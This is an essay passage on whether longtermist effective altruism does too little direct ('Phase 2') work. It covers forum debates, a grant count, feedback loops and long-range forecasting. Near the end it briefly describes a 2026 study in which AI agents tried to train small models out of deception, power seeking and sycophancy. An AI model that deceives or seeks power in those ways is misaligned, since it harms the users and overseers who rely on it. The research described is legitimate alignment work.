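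In the discussion below his post, Cotton-Barratt argued that direct work also keeps the movement honest. His slogan was "Phase 2 work guarantees EA isn't a Ponzi scheme". He could imagine a corrupt version of effective altruism that kept gathering resources and never used them well. Such a movement could still tell a powerful story about its importance, but it would find it much harder to point to achievements.

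"Guarantees" is too strong, because a movement could run a few impressive projects for show and waste the rest of its money. But recruits can check a completed project more easily than a promise about what the movement will do once it is bigger. Longtermists especially needed such evidence in 2022, since most of the movement's best-known achievements, such as bednets and cage-free commitments, were in other causes.

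### Why so little direct work was done

Several commenters on Cotton-Barratt's post blamed the community's culture. One mentioned the personality tests that companies use on retreats, which sort people into types such as "analytic" and "driver". The commenter called the tests "bullshitty" but thought that effective altruists would cluster heavily among the analysts, while people who are very good at getting things done, such as Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk, are drivers. Analysts may find drivers hard to trust because drivers' plans are often obscure and can seem unrealistic. The commenter also thought that effective altruists had done little to reduce the damage from COVID-19 compared with outsiders such as Fast Grants, a quick funding programme for research on the virus. They suggested taking on some practical projects, even if these were not the best for the long-term future, to find out who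 was good in a crisis.

Cotton-Barratt agreed with much of this but wanted teams that combined both types. He thought people doing longtermist work need good analysts working closely with them because they get so little feedback on whether their work helps.

A simpler explanation is that direct work is hard to start. One commenter on Wildeford's essay said that Harvard's effective altruism group had sometimes struggled to find anything to do besides talks and outreach. Another, on Shah's, said that part-time meta work is easy to find and sometimes very valuable, whereas few people can do direct work part-time. People who start as volunteers in meta work may then make it their career without noticing that the easy gains are gone. If this is the main cause, creating more jobs in direct work would help more than changing attitudes.

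Other commenters on Cotton-Barratt's post thought that funders were driving practical people away. One had been trying to do Phase 2 work and had been told that they shouldn't expand, that more research had to come first, and that any interaction with the real world was too risky. Another described British court cases about whether the government could keep its use of AI secret. When this person proposed paying experts to help the side that wanted transparency, alignment researchers reacted as if the idea were extremely dangerous.

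### The dispute over policy funding

Four months later, *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* made the complaint about a particular funder. Its author, who writes as weeatquince, could find only one grant for influencing policy in the fund's public reports, though staff had mentioned at least one more. Weeatquince also knew of five rejected applicants, including three groups that wanted to start something like a think tank. Some applicants said the fund had warned them of serious risks it could not specify, or had told them that an anonymous person had vetoed their project. Weeatquince acknowledged that the evidence was circumstantial and that all the rejected projects might have been bad.

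Asya Bergal, who then headed the fund and has since argued for more capacity building, defended its higher bar for projects that deal with policymakers. She argued that such a project might promote a harmful policy or make an important issue partisan. It might also make people who care about the long-term future look incompetent, or discourage better projects from starting because the space seemed taken. She expected little benefit from many of the applications, because she did not think the community had very good concrete requests to make of policymakers on AI. Muehlhauser broadly agreed.

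Another fund manager, Habryka, described himself as probably the most sceptical of policy work. He asked applicants how they would overcome obstacles that seemed to make most policy work ineffective, and said he asked alignment researchers similar questions. When a commenter objected that longtermists had funded hardly any policy work, he replied that Open Philanthropy's largest grant so far had gone to CSET, a policy research centre, and that he knew of at least $20 million more. Nearly everyone who applied to the fund for policy work asked it not to publish a description of their grant. A count of published grants, like weeatquince's, will therefore miss some of this work.

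Weeatquince also worried that very few projects would get through if several advisers could each veto them and disagreed about what makes a good project. If each adviser independently rejected 40% of applications, two advisers would let 36% through, and four would let through only 13%. Habryka said the fund rarely consulted more than one or two experts, but admitted that it might consult more about policy than about other subjects.

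The most detailed criticism of Bergal's reasons came from Ian David Moss, who knew how several of the movement's funders made decisions. He thought those reasons exaggerated the risks of policy work. He expected that harmful proposals would rarely become law, because lobbyists, officials and think tanks with other interests would resist them. Carrick Flynn had run for Congress in 2022 with backing from effective altruist donors and lost in the Democratic primary, and his campaign had not turned longtermism into a partisan issue. Moss added that funders almost never considered the harm that doing nothing might cause.

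Bergal accepted that most grants were very unlikely to lead to harmful laws or partisanship. She still thought people could get meetings with policymakers and leave a bad impression without changing any policy, and she had seen other projects suffer because newcomers thought the area was already covered. But her main disagreement with Moss was about the benefits. None of the rejected projects she remembered had seemed likely to do a huge amount of good.

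Weeatquince returned to this point in September. In two years of policy work in Britain, they had never run short of low-risk things to ask for, and they pointed to a database of more than 250 proposals for reducing existential risk. They agreed that British AI policy had very little chance of reducing the risk from AI. But they estimated that AI was about three times as likely to cause a catastrophe as engineered diseases and unknown dangers, and that British policy could address those other dangers about six times as easily. On these rough figures, policy work on the other dangers would reduce risk twice as much for the same effort.

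Whether the fund's bar was too high depends on the quality of projects that outsiders could not examine. Bergal's explanation fits Cotton-Barratt's account of complements. She funded little direct work on AI policy because she saw few good policy requests to make, and people who might have developed better ones had reason to doubt that anyone would pay to pursue them. Her reason is weaker now than it was in 2022 because lists of AI policy goals have since appeared.

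### The shortage of new ideas

In *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?* (December 2025), Yarrow Bouchard made a broader complaint, having found no longtermist intervention that met four conditions. The intervention had to be supported by strong evidence and reasoning, and people had to be able to carry it out now or soon. It also had to be new since 2017, when the word "longtermism" was coined, and not already justified by concern for the near future.

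Work on existential risk failed because philosophers had argued for it long before 2017. People have pursued economic growth and moral progress for centuries, and both bring benefits within a lifetime. Space exploration might help the far future, but waiting a few decades would do little harm. Another proposal was investing donations for a century or more. Bouchard objected that this leaves open what the money is for, and that within 500 years such funds would grow to hold between 40% and 100% of society's wealth.

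Several people replied that the 2017 cutoff was arbitrary. One said that the many projects to reduce existential risk were the obvious answer to Bouchard's question, and that an old idea can still be neglected. Another argued that longtermism could be important without producing any new projects if it changed how people prioritized existing ones. For example, someone might think global development does the most for people alive today, but put preventing pandemics first because of how many people could live in the future. A third compared this to GLP-1 drugs, which doctors already used for diabetes when researchers discovered how well they worked against obesity, giving people with obesity a new reason to take them.

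Bouchard conceded that if a new idea showed that society should spend twice as much on asteroid defence, the extra spending would count as a new intervention. But Bouchard maintained that the arguments for the extra spending were older than the word "longtermism", and that longtermism's promoters had presented it as newer than it was.

For someone deciding whether to do more direct work, the replies are more useful than the original conditions. A project to prevent pandemics is just as worthwhile if people thought of it before 2017 or if it would also help people alive today. Bouchard's complaint is more relevant to longtermist research, and OscarD (2025) had raised a similar concern two months earlier in *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?*. OscarD imagined a junior adviser at a major organisation reading the collection *Essays on Longtermism* for new insights that could significantly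 change what the organisation does. OscarD found surprisingly few, but admitted that this was a high bar for organisations that had already thought a lot about these questions.

In arguing for waiting, Ord assumed that people would later know more about what to do. If general research on longtermism now produces little new advice, longtermists will have to get more of that knowledge by working out specific plans and trying them.

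## The case that the distinction misleads

Cotton-Barratt's complaint that there is too little Phase 2 work depends on being able to tell which work is Phase 2. Several readers of his post tried to apply his test and either got stuck or reached different answers from his. Their objections matter for the size of the problem he described, because his figures depend on how he sorted the work.

### Who disappears?

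Aaron Scher, the student organiser who saw no promising direct project on alignment, agreed that longtermists should carry out more projects. But in his comment on *Longtermist EA needs more Phase 2 work*, he said he was confused about whether the community disappearing meant that the people vanish or only the community that connects them. His example was MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp. It leaves nothing behind if its participants vanish, but if they survive, they keep their new skills and will probably do something useful with them. Scher said he would keep working on alignment if the community disappeared, and he thought many effective altruists he knew would do the same.

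If the people survive, a lot of recruitment and training passes the test. Cotton-Barratt can't have wanted that, since he gave recruitment as an example of work that fails. But removing the people also causes a problem. Scher would have considered it a huge win if all of OpenAI's voting directors were effective altruists or shared the movement's beliefs about AI. The test would remove the directors who belonged to the community and keep those who only agreed with it. The work that persuaded them would then count as Phase 1 or Phase 2 depending on whether they had joined, which might make no difference to how they voted.

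Scher also asked when to judge the effects, since a degree may do nothing for the world until years later. He assumed that convincing top AI researchers to work on alignment was Phase 2, whereas Cotton-Barratt counted that kind of recruitment as Phase 1.

Cotton-Barratt admitted that he had not defined the concepts perfectly, but he left them as they were because he expected any new version to have flaws too. He wanted them partly because he worried about a Ponzi scheme, and partly because he thought that regularly asking what people could concretely do now would keep the movement's priorities realistic. That is a fair answer if the test is meant as a warning sign, but it is less help to anyone who wants to use the test to measure how much Phase 2 work there is.

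### What a pass is worth

Scher did not accept the alignment textbook as an example either. He estimated that the book was about 50 steps from a safe outcome, or about 10 if it contained a solution to alignment. A reader might get a job at an AI company, rise to a position of influence, use something from the book to make one model slightly safer, and publish a paper about it. Dozens of others would have to do similar things before anyone could combine the results. He also thought that if the alignment community disappeared, humanity's chances of survival would fall by at least half, since almost nobody else was working on the problem. The textbook would still do a little good, but hardly anyone would be left to take the remaining steps.

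Cotton-Barratt did not defend the textbook in his reply, and said he was very worried that much of the community's existing AI work was missing the point.

Scher was right that passing the test is weak evidence of value. Suppose the textbook does 100 units of good with the community and 5 without it, while a policy brief does 4 units either way. Both pass, but without the community the textbook would lose 95% of its value and the brief would lose none. A recruiter who does 50 units with the community and none without it fails, despite doing over twelve times as much good as the brief. Asking how much of the benefit would remain would be more informative than asking whether any would.

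The number of steps doesn't favour recruitment, though. Someone who joins the field because of a campus group still has to produce research, and that research has to get from a paper into a working AI system, just as the textbook's ideas do. The long chain is a reason to doubt both kinds of work until someone explains how the later steps would happen.

### The same research in either phase

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, asked for more examples of Phase 2 work. He thought most of his own research qualified, but was less sure about Redwood Research, Rohin Shah's work at DeepMind and Chris Olah's at Anthropic. Olah is known for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

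Cotton-Barratt thought Steinhardt's research looked like Phase 2. He also put Olah's older work in Phase 2 and Redwood's work in Phase 1, though he said Redwood might later produce something that belonged in Phase 2. He had not followed Olah's newer research, but said it was Phase 1 if the insights mostly stayed inside Anthropic and Phase 2 if Olah released them in a way that improved general understanding. A decision about publication can therefore change the label without changing the research, and a funder may have to decide whether to pay for a project before anyone knows its phase.

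Buck Shlegeris of Redwood disagreed about his own organisation. Redwood was working on adversarial training, which means finding inputs that make a model fail and training it to handle them. Shlegeris thought both this and Redwood's interpretability research were closer to Phase 2 than Olah's older work. Cotton-Barratt accepted that Shlegeris might be right, and noticed that he himself had been thinking about Olah's work in a more distant way than Redwood's. He asked whether Shlegeris expected adversarial training to have direct uses or just meant that there were fewer steps before someone could apply it.

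The two men may have been using different criteria. Research can be one step from use by a longtermist organisation, or ten steps from use by people who have never heard of longtermism. Cotton-Barratt's test depends on who takes those steps, but people can easily judge by the number of steps instead.

He found the distinction ambiguous in another way, because it depends on whether future alignment researchers will belong to the longtermist community. Work that only they can use is Phase 1 if they do and Phase 2 if they don't. The answer may have changed since 2022. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal says that before 2023 many more of the people doing useful work on AI safety came to it through effective altruism, whereas newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. As more of its readers come from outside the movement, an alignment paper can move towards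 Phase 2 even though its content stays the same.

### Whose work counts

Lincoln Quirk, who ran the mobile money company Wave, asked whom Cotton-Barratt meant by "we". He had founded Wave on effective altruist principles, and it had more than 2,000 staff, but he assumed that nobody was counting them because they didn't spend time on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought projects carrying the movement's label would obviously lean towards Phase 1. In his view, the projects it had only influenced were far larger in total, mostly invisible to forum readers and bound to lean towards Phase 2.

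Jeff Kaufman suggested that Wave was missing because Cotton-Barratt was discussing only longtermists. Cotton-Barratt confirmed this, and said he would count Wave if someone concerned about the far future had concluded that a company like it was among the best ways to help. Quirk said he had not been considering longtermism when Wave began, and conceded that this weakened his objection somewhat.

The objection still has some force for longtermist work. Cotton-Barratt conceded in his reply that his sample was probably biased. He didn't expect all Phase 2 work to happen under the movement's own label, but he said the part that did should at least be producing plans that connected with the work elsewhere. He thought it was failing to do so.

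Kaufman later proposed counting work as longtermist if its funder had longtermist reasons for supporting it. He would therefore include Open Philanthropy's grants to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, even though the center is older than effective altruism. Under this rule, the same researcher's salary counts when Open Philanthropy pays it but not when a government does. That makes sense for a study of what longtermists choose to support, but anyone applying the rule has to know why each funder gave the money.

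### One grant in 24

Cotton-Barratt's post gave no source for its estimates of under 5% and then under 10%. Ben Todd asked for a list of recent Open Philanthropy grants sorted by phase, which would help him understand the distinction and might make the claim more convincing. Cotton-Barratt replied with what he called a "quick and dirty" version, covering grants from the previous nine months that seemed to have a longtermist motive. Of the 24 that were clearly longtermist, he put one clearly in Phase 2.

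This was the only count anyone offered in the discussion. One in 24 is about 4%, which fits his guesses, but the count isn't an independent check on them because he made both. He also said he might well have put some grants in the wrong category.

He was open about the doubtful cases. A couple more grants might well have been Phase 2, and a handful might have been, though he was sceptical. Another three were clearly Phase 2, but he did not know whether the motive was longtermist. The share changes a great deal as these are added, taking "a couple" as two and "a handful" as five:

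| Grants treated as Phase 2 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The one clear case | 1 of 24 | 4% |
| Plus the couple that might well be | 3 of 24 | 13% |
| Plus the handful he was sceptical about | 8 of 24 | 33% |
| Plus the three with an uncertain motive | 11 of 27 | 41% |

The last row is an upper limit on Cotton-Barratt's own judgments, and he would not have endorsed it. Most of the grants are Phase 1 in every row, so his broad claim holds. The figure of 5% or 10% is much less secure, because two borderline grants are enough to push the share above it.

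Counting grants also ignores their size. The largest was $38.9 million over three years to CSET, the policy research centre (Good Ventures, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, 2021). The second largest was $13.3 million over four years to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on trends in AI and computing (Good Ventures, *Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, 2022). Cotton-Barratt saw the MIT research as Phase 1 because it looked useful mainly for future strategy by "our crowd".

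CSET is harder to classify. Todd thought he could see why it was Phase 1, and Scher argued that policymakers would not read reports from people who had disappeared. But a report that officials have already acted on no longer depends on its authors. The Hewlett Foundation, another funder, says in *Georgetown University* (2024) that CSET provides decision makers with analysis and has helped policy leaders respond to the rapid expansion of AI. A funder is likely to describe its own grantee generously, and this description came two years after the count, but it suggests that people outside the movement use CSET's work.

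Moving CSET to Phase 2 would raise the count from one grant to two. It would matter more in dollars. Even if each of the other 23 grants had been as large as MIT's, CSET would have received 11% of the money:

38.9 ÷ (38.9 + 23 × 13.3) = 0.11

One disputed label could therefore push the share of money above 10%.

Grants may also be a poor sample of effort. Counting only grants leaves out students who run campus groups as volunteers, which understates Phase 1, and longtermists who take jobs in government ministries, which understates Phase 2. Nobody can say which omission is larger without a count of such people.

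### Work that does both

Some activities build capacity and change the world at once, which makes them hard to assign to either phase. Sixteen months before he proposed the two phases, Cotton-Barratt (2020) argued in *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* that most of what longtermists call spending is investment. Money for research, books or career development often brings the community new supporters or influence. He thought "pure spending" was probably rare. His deliberately artificial example was a gift to the leading AI company to increase its lead and make the race less competitive. For the gift to be pure spending, the company's greater influence would also have to make no difference to the wider culture.

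He gave other examples that are hard to reconcile with his later test. Better voting systems and less corruption would help the world even if longtermists disappeared, so work on them passes that test. But in 2020 he listed both as possible long-term investments, because a society with better institutions might eventually devote more resources to longtermist aims.

In a comment on that post, Max Daniel pointed out that some apparent investments are less flexible than they look. If new AI safety researchers would refuse to switch to climate change even after it turned out to matter more, recruiting them is partly a commitment to one cause, whereas a donor who saves money can still choose another.

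Training programmes produce research as well as researchers. Marius Hobbhahn used his time on MATS to develop a research agenda, run experiments and find the first members of Apollo Research, which he now leads. He told Bergal that Apollo would not exist without the programme. Research organisations also train people. Adam Kaufman did his MATS placement at Redwood, took time off university and has worked at Redwood since. Bergal says direct work can also build capacity when successful research shows outsiders that a subject contains important work to do.

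An accountant can choose a rule for dividing the cost of such a programme between the phases, but no single rule is correct, just as there is no single correct way to divide the cost of a sheep's feed between wool and meat. It is easier to ask what would change if the programme spent another month on research or admitted another ten students.

The same problem arises within one person's job when researchers follow Ryan Greenblatt's advice to combine direct work with capacity building, which he sees as complements. Shlegeris encourages Redwood's staff to do some capacity building and plans to do a good deal himself. If ten researchers each spend one day of a five-day week mentoring newcomers, counting by job title gives ten direct workers and no capacity builders, while counting by hours gives 20% capacity building. Neither count measures whether mentoring improves their research or whether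 doing research makes them better mentors.

### Asking about the whole portfolio

The test works better on a community's whole portfolio of projects than on single projects, and Cotton-Barratt said his claim was about the portfolio. A funder can ask what would remain in other people's hands if all its grantees disappeared, and worry if the answer is very little. It can do this without deciding which phase each grant belongs to, and then ask which project would add most to what remains.

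Across a whole portfolio, mistakes in different directions may partly cancel, but a mistake about a large category of work will not. Cotton-Barratt thought his percentages might be wrong, particularly because so much AI work was ambiguous. Alignment research is a big enough part of longtermism that one decision about how to classify it could change the result.

A better measurement would start with rules on whether people disappear along with their organisations, who counts as a longtermist and how many years to allow for results. It would sample working hours as well as money, and include people in government, companies and volunteer groups. The people sorting projects could estimate what share of each project's benefit would survive instead of answering yes or no, which would work better for the textbook and the training programme.

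Several people should sort the grants independently, ideally including some from outside the movement. Their overall rate of agreement could be misleading. If two sorters each put one of 24 grants in Phase 2 but choose different ones, they agree on 22 of the 24, or 92%, without agreeing on any example of Phase 2 work. The study would therefore need to report agreement on Phase 2 grants separately.

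The researchers would also need to find out, a few years later, who had used the results. For CSET, they could ask officials which reports had affected a decision. For Olah's research, they could look for people outside Anthropic and the longtermist community who had built on it.

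## Can longtermists tell whether their work succeeds?

Finding out who used a piece of research doesn't show whether the research made a catastrophe less likely. To learn that, longtermists would need a feedback loop, in which they observe results soon enough to correct their work. They would also have to repeat the work often enough to tell a pattern from luck, and compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

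### A health programme and an existential risk

Researchers can test health programmes such as vitamin A supplements for young children in this way. GiveWell estimated in 2021 that supplements from the charity Helen Keller International saved a life for about every $3,000 spent. At that rate, $1 million saves about 333 lives. The philosopher Christian Tarsney used GiveWell's estimate as a benchmark in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023).

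In a randomised trial, chance decides which children get the supplements. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each group has 10,000 children, and within a year 200 die without supplements and 160 die with them. If the supplements did nothing, chance would typically produce a gap of about 19 deaths (the square root of 200 + 160), so a gap of 40 is good evidence that they work. The comparison shows roughly how many children the supplements saved, though not which ones. If there had been no gap, the charity could have changed the dose and tested again, or stopped.

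Work on existential risk has none of these advantages. Success means that no catastrophe happens, which is also what people would see if the danger had never been real. Suppose a programme, if it works, cuts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe is then 98% if the programme works and 96% if it doesn't. Someone who initially gave the programme a 50% chance of working should raise that to 50.5% after twenty safe years.

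Twenty years is also too long to wait for a correction, because the staff will have made most of their decisions by then. They can't try again after an extinction, and they can't observe what would have happened without the programme.

Smaller events can provide some feedback. An outbreak of an ordinary disease can show whether hospitals notice a new infection quickly, and a present-day AI system may deceive its users in a test. How much people can learn from these events depends on how closely they resemble the catastrophe longtermists fear.

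### What each kind of work measures

In *Longtermist EA needs more Phase 2 work*, Cotton-Barratt gave better feedback loops as one reason to do some Phase 2 work early, but didn't explain how they would work. The commenter who wanted AI experts to help in British court cases argued the point more fully, writing that such an attempt might fail or have unintended consequences, but that people get better at acting only by trying it and learning from the results.

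Another commenter thought that direct work could change what the community should prepare for. If people working on AI found that foreign governments would not adopt longtermists' safety methods, solving the technical problem would no longer be enough. Longtermists might also have to make sure that a careful developer built advanced AI first. Years of discussion in a reading group might not reveal whether governments would adopt the methods.

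Direct work can therefore show whether people are able to carry out a plan. If a government agrees to make AI companies test their models, longtermists learn that they can win such a rule. They still don't know whether the tests will catch a dangerous model or whether companies will move their work to another country. They know even less about whether the rule will make life better in 500 years.

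Trevor Levin, who works on AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, wrote in 2026 that capacity building "often has more social contact and shorter feedback loops than other types of work", in a comment that Bergal included in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. He was explaining why people find the work rewarding, and made no claim about how easily anyone could measure its effect on AI risk.

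Two typical projects show how both men could be right. The times in the table are only rough.

| When people find out | A briefing for a ministry | A weekend workshop for students |
|---|---|---|
| Within days | Whether officials were interested | Whether students were interested |
| Within a year or two | Whether the ministry changed a rule | Whether students took jobs in AI safety |
| After several years | Whether companies became more careful | Whether the students' work made AI systems safer |
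| Perhaps never | Whether the rule prevented a catastrophe | Whether their work prevented a catastrophe |

The workshop's organisers can run it again next month with a better programme, while the people briefing the ministry may wait a year for another chance, which supports Levin's remark about speed. But a change in a ministry's rules happens outside the community, while a student's new job may be inside it. Cotton-Barratt's claim is strongest if better feedback means more contact with the outside world. It is weaker as a claim about all Phase 2 work, because someone who wrote the alignment textbook he mentions might never find out whether it had helped anyone.

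Quick feedback can also mislead people if it measures the wrong thing. Organisations often rely on a proxy, something they can measure in place of an outcome they can't observe. Suppose a training programme with 50 places judges itself by how many participants take jobs in AI safety. In its first year it admits newcomers, and 25 take such jobs, 10 of whom would have done so anyway. The organisers notice that applicants who already know the field do better, so the next year they admit more of them. This time 40 take jobs in the field, but 36 would have done so anyway.

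The programme's success rate has risen from 50% to 80%, while the number of people it adds to the field has fallen from 15 to 4. The organisers reacted sensibly to the success rate, but if they had received it every month instead of every year, they might have made the same mistake sooner. Career surveys are an attempt to measure the programme's effect by asking people what influenced them, but the organisers would learn more by following similar applicants they had turned away.

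Direct work can go wrong in the same way. A policy group that counts how many of its recommendations a government accepts will be tempted to recommend what officials already planned to do. Longtermists therefore need to consider both how fast any feedback loop is and how closely its measure follows the outcome they want.

### How well people predict the long run

Longtermists who can't observe the final result have to predict it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) investigated how accurate forecasts are ten or more years ahead. He searched for studies that had checked large collections of old forecasts and commissioned a new one from researchers who had done such studies before. His main finding was that we can learn very little from past forecasts, because so few people made them in a way that anyone can score.

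Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. We can compare a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 with the true figure of about 6.1 billion. But a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 included no criteria for what would count as one. Most forecasters also left out how confident they were, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time had judged their own knowledge well, by claiming to be 50% sure, or had been overconfident, by claiming to be 90% sure.

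A high success rate may also just mean that the questions were easy. To find out, researchers need to know how well a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have done, and they usually don't. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by its model of random guessing. The choice of model matters a lot because random guesses are right half the time on questions with two possible answers but have no obvious success rate on open questions about future technology.

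The best evidence he found came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts precise questions about politics and economics up to 25 years ahead. When Tetlock reported the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones. Most of the forecasts he called long-term looked three to five years ahead. The experts' accuracy fell towards chance on longer-range forecasts but stayed significantly above it, though people often cite the study as showing that experts do no better than chance after five years. Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than he had expected. Tetlock was more pessimistic and saw no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit.

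Tetlock's later and better-known Good Judgment Project mostly asked about events one to six months away. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* notes that there seems to be no collection of forecasts over periods of more than a century from which to draw conclusions.

Longtermists need to predict which of their actions will have effects that matter, and even an excellent forecasting record would not necessarily show that they can. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, an early draft of the 2023 paper, pointed out that some predictions about the far future are easy but useless. Anyone can predict that the universe will contain more than 100 stars in a billion years, but nobody can do much about it. Someone who shines a laser pointer at the sky can predict that the light will still be travelling in a billion years, but that effect doesn't matter. A forecaster might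 correctly predict that a country will regulate AI and still have no idea whether a particular grant made regulation more likely.

The forecasting evidence fits Ord's idea of nearsightedness, which is a reason to delay specific work. But people who build capacity also rely on a long-range prediction that the community will last, keep its values, and later use its people and money well. None of the studies Muehlhauser examined tested such predictions.

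### Whether some effects last

Some philosophers think longtermists can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing their actions carefully. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) agreed that many actions have long-run effects that are hard to predict, but argued that some don't. They compared the world to a golf ball on a windy green. Nobody can predict where the ball will be in an hour while it is on the grass, but it stays in place once it falls into a hole.

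They called such a condition a persistent state. Human extinction is one, because humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival is another, though it is less likely to last. Someone who makes extinction less likely this century can expect a lasting benefit without predicting anything else about the next thousand years. People who don't think extinction would be so bad can try to influence other persistent states, such as the values of AI systems that might last indefinitely.

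The argument relies on how many people might live in the future. Greaves and colleagues assumed a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for another billion years, with ten billion people in each century, which gives an expected 100 trillion future people. If £1 billion of grants lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. They estimated that the best short-term charities would save about 4 lives with the same money.

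On these figures, the grants would match the best charities even if they lowered the risk by only 4 in a billion. 4 in a billion of 100 trillion people is 400,000 lives, which is also how many £1 billion given to the charities would save. This makes it hard to defeat the argument by disputing the exact size of the effect, but it also means the case can rest on a change in risk far too small for anyone to detect.

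The bigger worry is that the grants might raise the risk. One of the authors' two examples of beneficial work on AI was OpenAI, which also builds some of the most capable AI systems. Supporting it helps only if its safety work does more good than its other work does harm. The golf ball comparison shows why an effect might last, but not whether the effect will be good.

Greaves and colleagues also suggested saving money in a fund with a longtermist mission, which could pay out when a good opportunity arose. They thought the period before advanced AI came into wide use would be one such opportunity. By then the fund would be larger and its managers would probably know more. It is easy to check the fund's balance but hard to tell whether its managers have learned what to spend it on.

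Tarsney asked what happens if effects fade. Besides the forecasting evidence, he gave two reasons to expect that people can't predict their long-run influence. Small changes in a complex system can have large and unpredictable effects later, and there are few historical examples of people who predicted the effects of their choices centuries ahead. The founders of family fortunes may be an exception.

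His model compares two ways of spending $1 million. One buys vitamin A supplements, which he valued at 10,000 years of healthy life. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. From then on, he assumed, there is a constant yearly chance of an event that wipes out whatever difference the money made. Humanity might die out anyway, for example, or if it had already died out, another civilisation might take its place. In simplified form:

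expected value = p × ∫ V(t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, V(t) is the value of having a civilisation at time t, and r is the yearly rate of events that cancel the difference. The term e^(−rt) is the chance that no such event has happened by time t. If r is 0.000135, that chance is 87% after 1,000 years, 26% after 10,000 years, and about one in 730,000 after 100,000 years.

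*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* uses a deliberately pessimistic figure for p. Tarsney thought humanity could surely improve its chances of survival by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The result depends heavily on whether people settle other star systems. If they do, V(t) grows enormously, and the survival project is better than the supplements as long as r is below about 0.000135, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper. Tarsney considered that rate towards the high end of what is plausible, so the project would probably be better. Small errors in r matter a great deal because, in part of the range, a rate ten times lower makes the project about 10,000 times more valuable.

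If people stay on Earth, the project does much worse. Tarsney valued human life on Earth at 6 billion healthy years per year, so the project's expected gain is:

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ = 0.00012 healthy years per year

At that rate, the difference would have to last about 83 million years on average to match the supplements. But this estimate of p may be far too low. Tarsney also mentioned an estimate by Ben Todd that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point, which would make p at least 10⁻⁷. The difference would then have to last only about 17 years beyond the thousand-year mark. Nobody can tell from results which figure is closer to the truth, and Tarsney warned against taking any of these numbers too seriously.

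He concluded that longtermism does well if people are willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. If they are not, whether it does well may depend on claims about the far future that are plausible but far from obvious.

The model also assumes that people can put a precise probability on each outcome, but sometimes they haven't thought of the outcome at all. Anthony DiGiovanni addressed this problem, which he called unawareness, in 2025. Tarsney's draft gives a good example. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have imagined the existential risks that most worry people today, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, so a philanthropist who wanted to protect humanity's future could not have considered how a project would affect those risks.

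Having no reason to expect harm from effects nobody has thought of is not evidence that their harms and benefits balance. Longtermists therefore can't safely assume that these effects are as likely to be good as bad and cancel out. If the missing effects might be larger than the known ones, it is unclear whether the total effect is even good or bad.

Capacity building only partly solves this problem. A capable community can respond to new ideas as they appear, which helps with mistakes that people discover in time. But a larger community also has unexpected effects, such as drawing talented people into building the technology it worries about. The people who eventually spend its resources will also be unaware of many of the consequences of their choices.

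How much capacity building helps depends on why the far future is hard to influence. Tarsney distinguished two possibilities. Either some actions would do lasting good but people can't identify them, or no such actions exist. More knowledge would help only in the first case, which he thought somewhat more plausible. If he is right, unawareness weakens the case for building capacity but doesn't remove it. The capacity would have to include people who are getting better at working out what to do.

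### Measuring something nearer

Longtermists can't wait for the final result, so they look for something they can check sooner, such as whether they have reached an intermediate goal. Muehlhauser found little agreement on such goals in 2021. A commenter on *Longtermist EA needs more Phase 2 work* distinguished broad goals, such as more skilled immigration to the United States, from tactical ones, such as lobbying senators to expand a scheme that lets foreign students work there. The commenter thought a lack of good broad goals was holding up AI work. Cotton-Barratt agreed, but expected that finding them would also take some thought about tactics.

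The tactical goal gives clearer feedback, because people can see whether the scheme expands. It is much harder to tell whether more skilled immigrants would make AI safer, since some would work on safety and others would speed up AI development. Success with the senators does not help answer that question. Intermediate goals therefore help people get better at carrying out a plan, but people still need good reasons for choosing the plan.

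Another substitute is to make dated forecasts. A funder might predict a 40% chance that two AI companies will be using a grantee's safety test by the end of 2028. The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The funder would score (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 if the companies were using the test and (0 − 0.4)² = 0.16 if they weren't. One score is little evidence of accuracy, but after a few dozen forecasts the funder could see whether its 40% predictions came true about 40% of the time.

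In 2019, Open Philanthropy staff were already making forecasts about their grants. Muehlhauser wrote that they made them quickly and that most were too imprecise to score, because it was often impossible or impractical to state precisely what mattered most about a grant. A funder that forecasts only what is easy to define can build an excellent record on questions that matter little to its decisions.

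AI safety researchers can also run experiments on AI systems that already exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this research to AI agents. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents used its model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking and agreeing with users who are wrong.

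For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then used the score to choose its next attempt. This is close to an ideal feedback loop because the results were measurable and quick, the agents made many attempts, and the untrained model provided a comparison.

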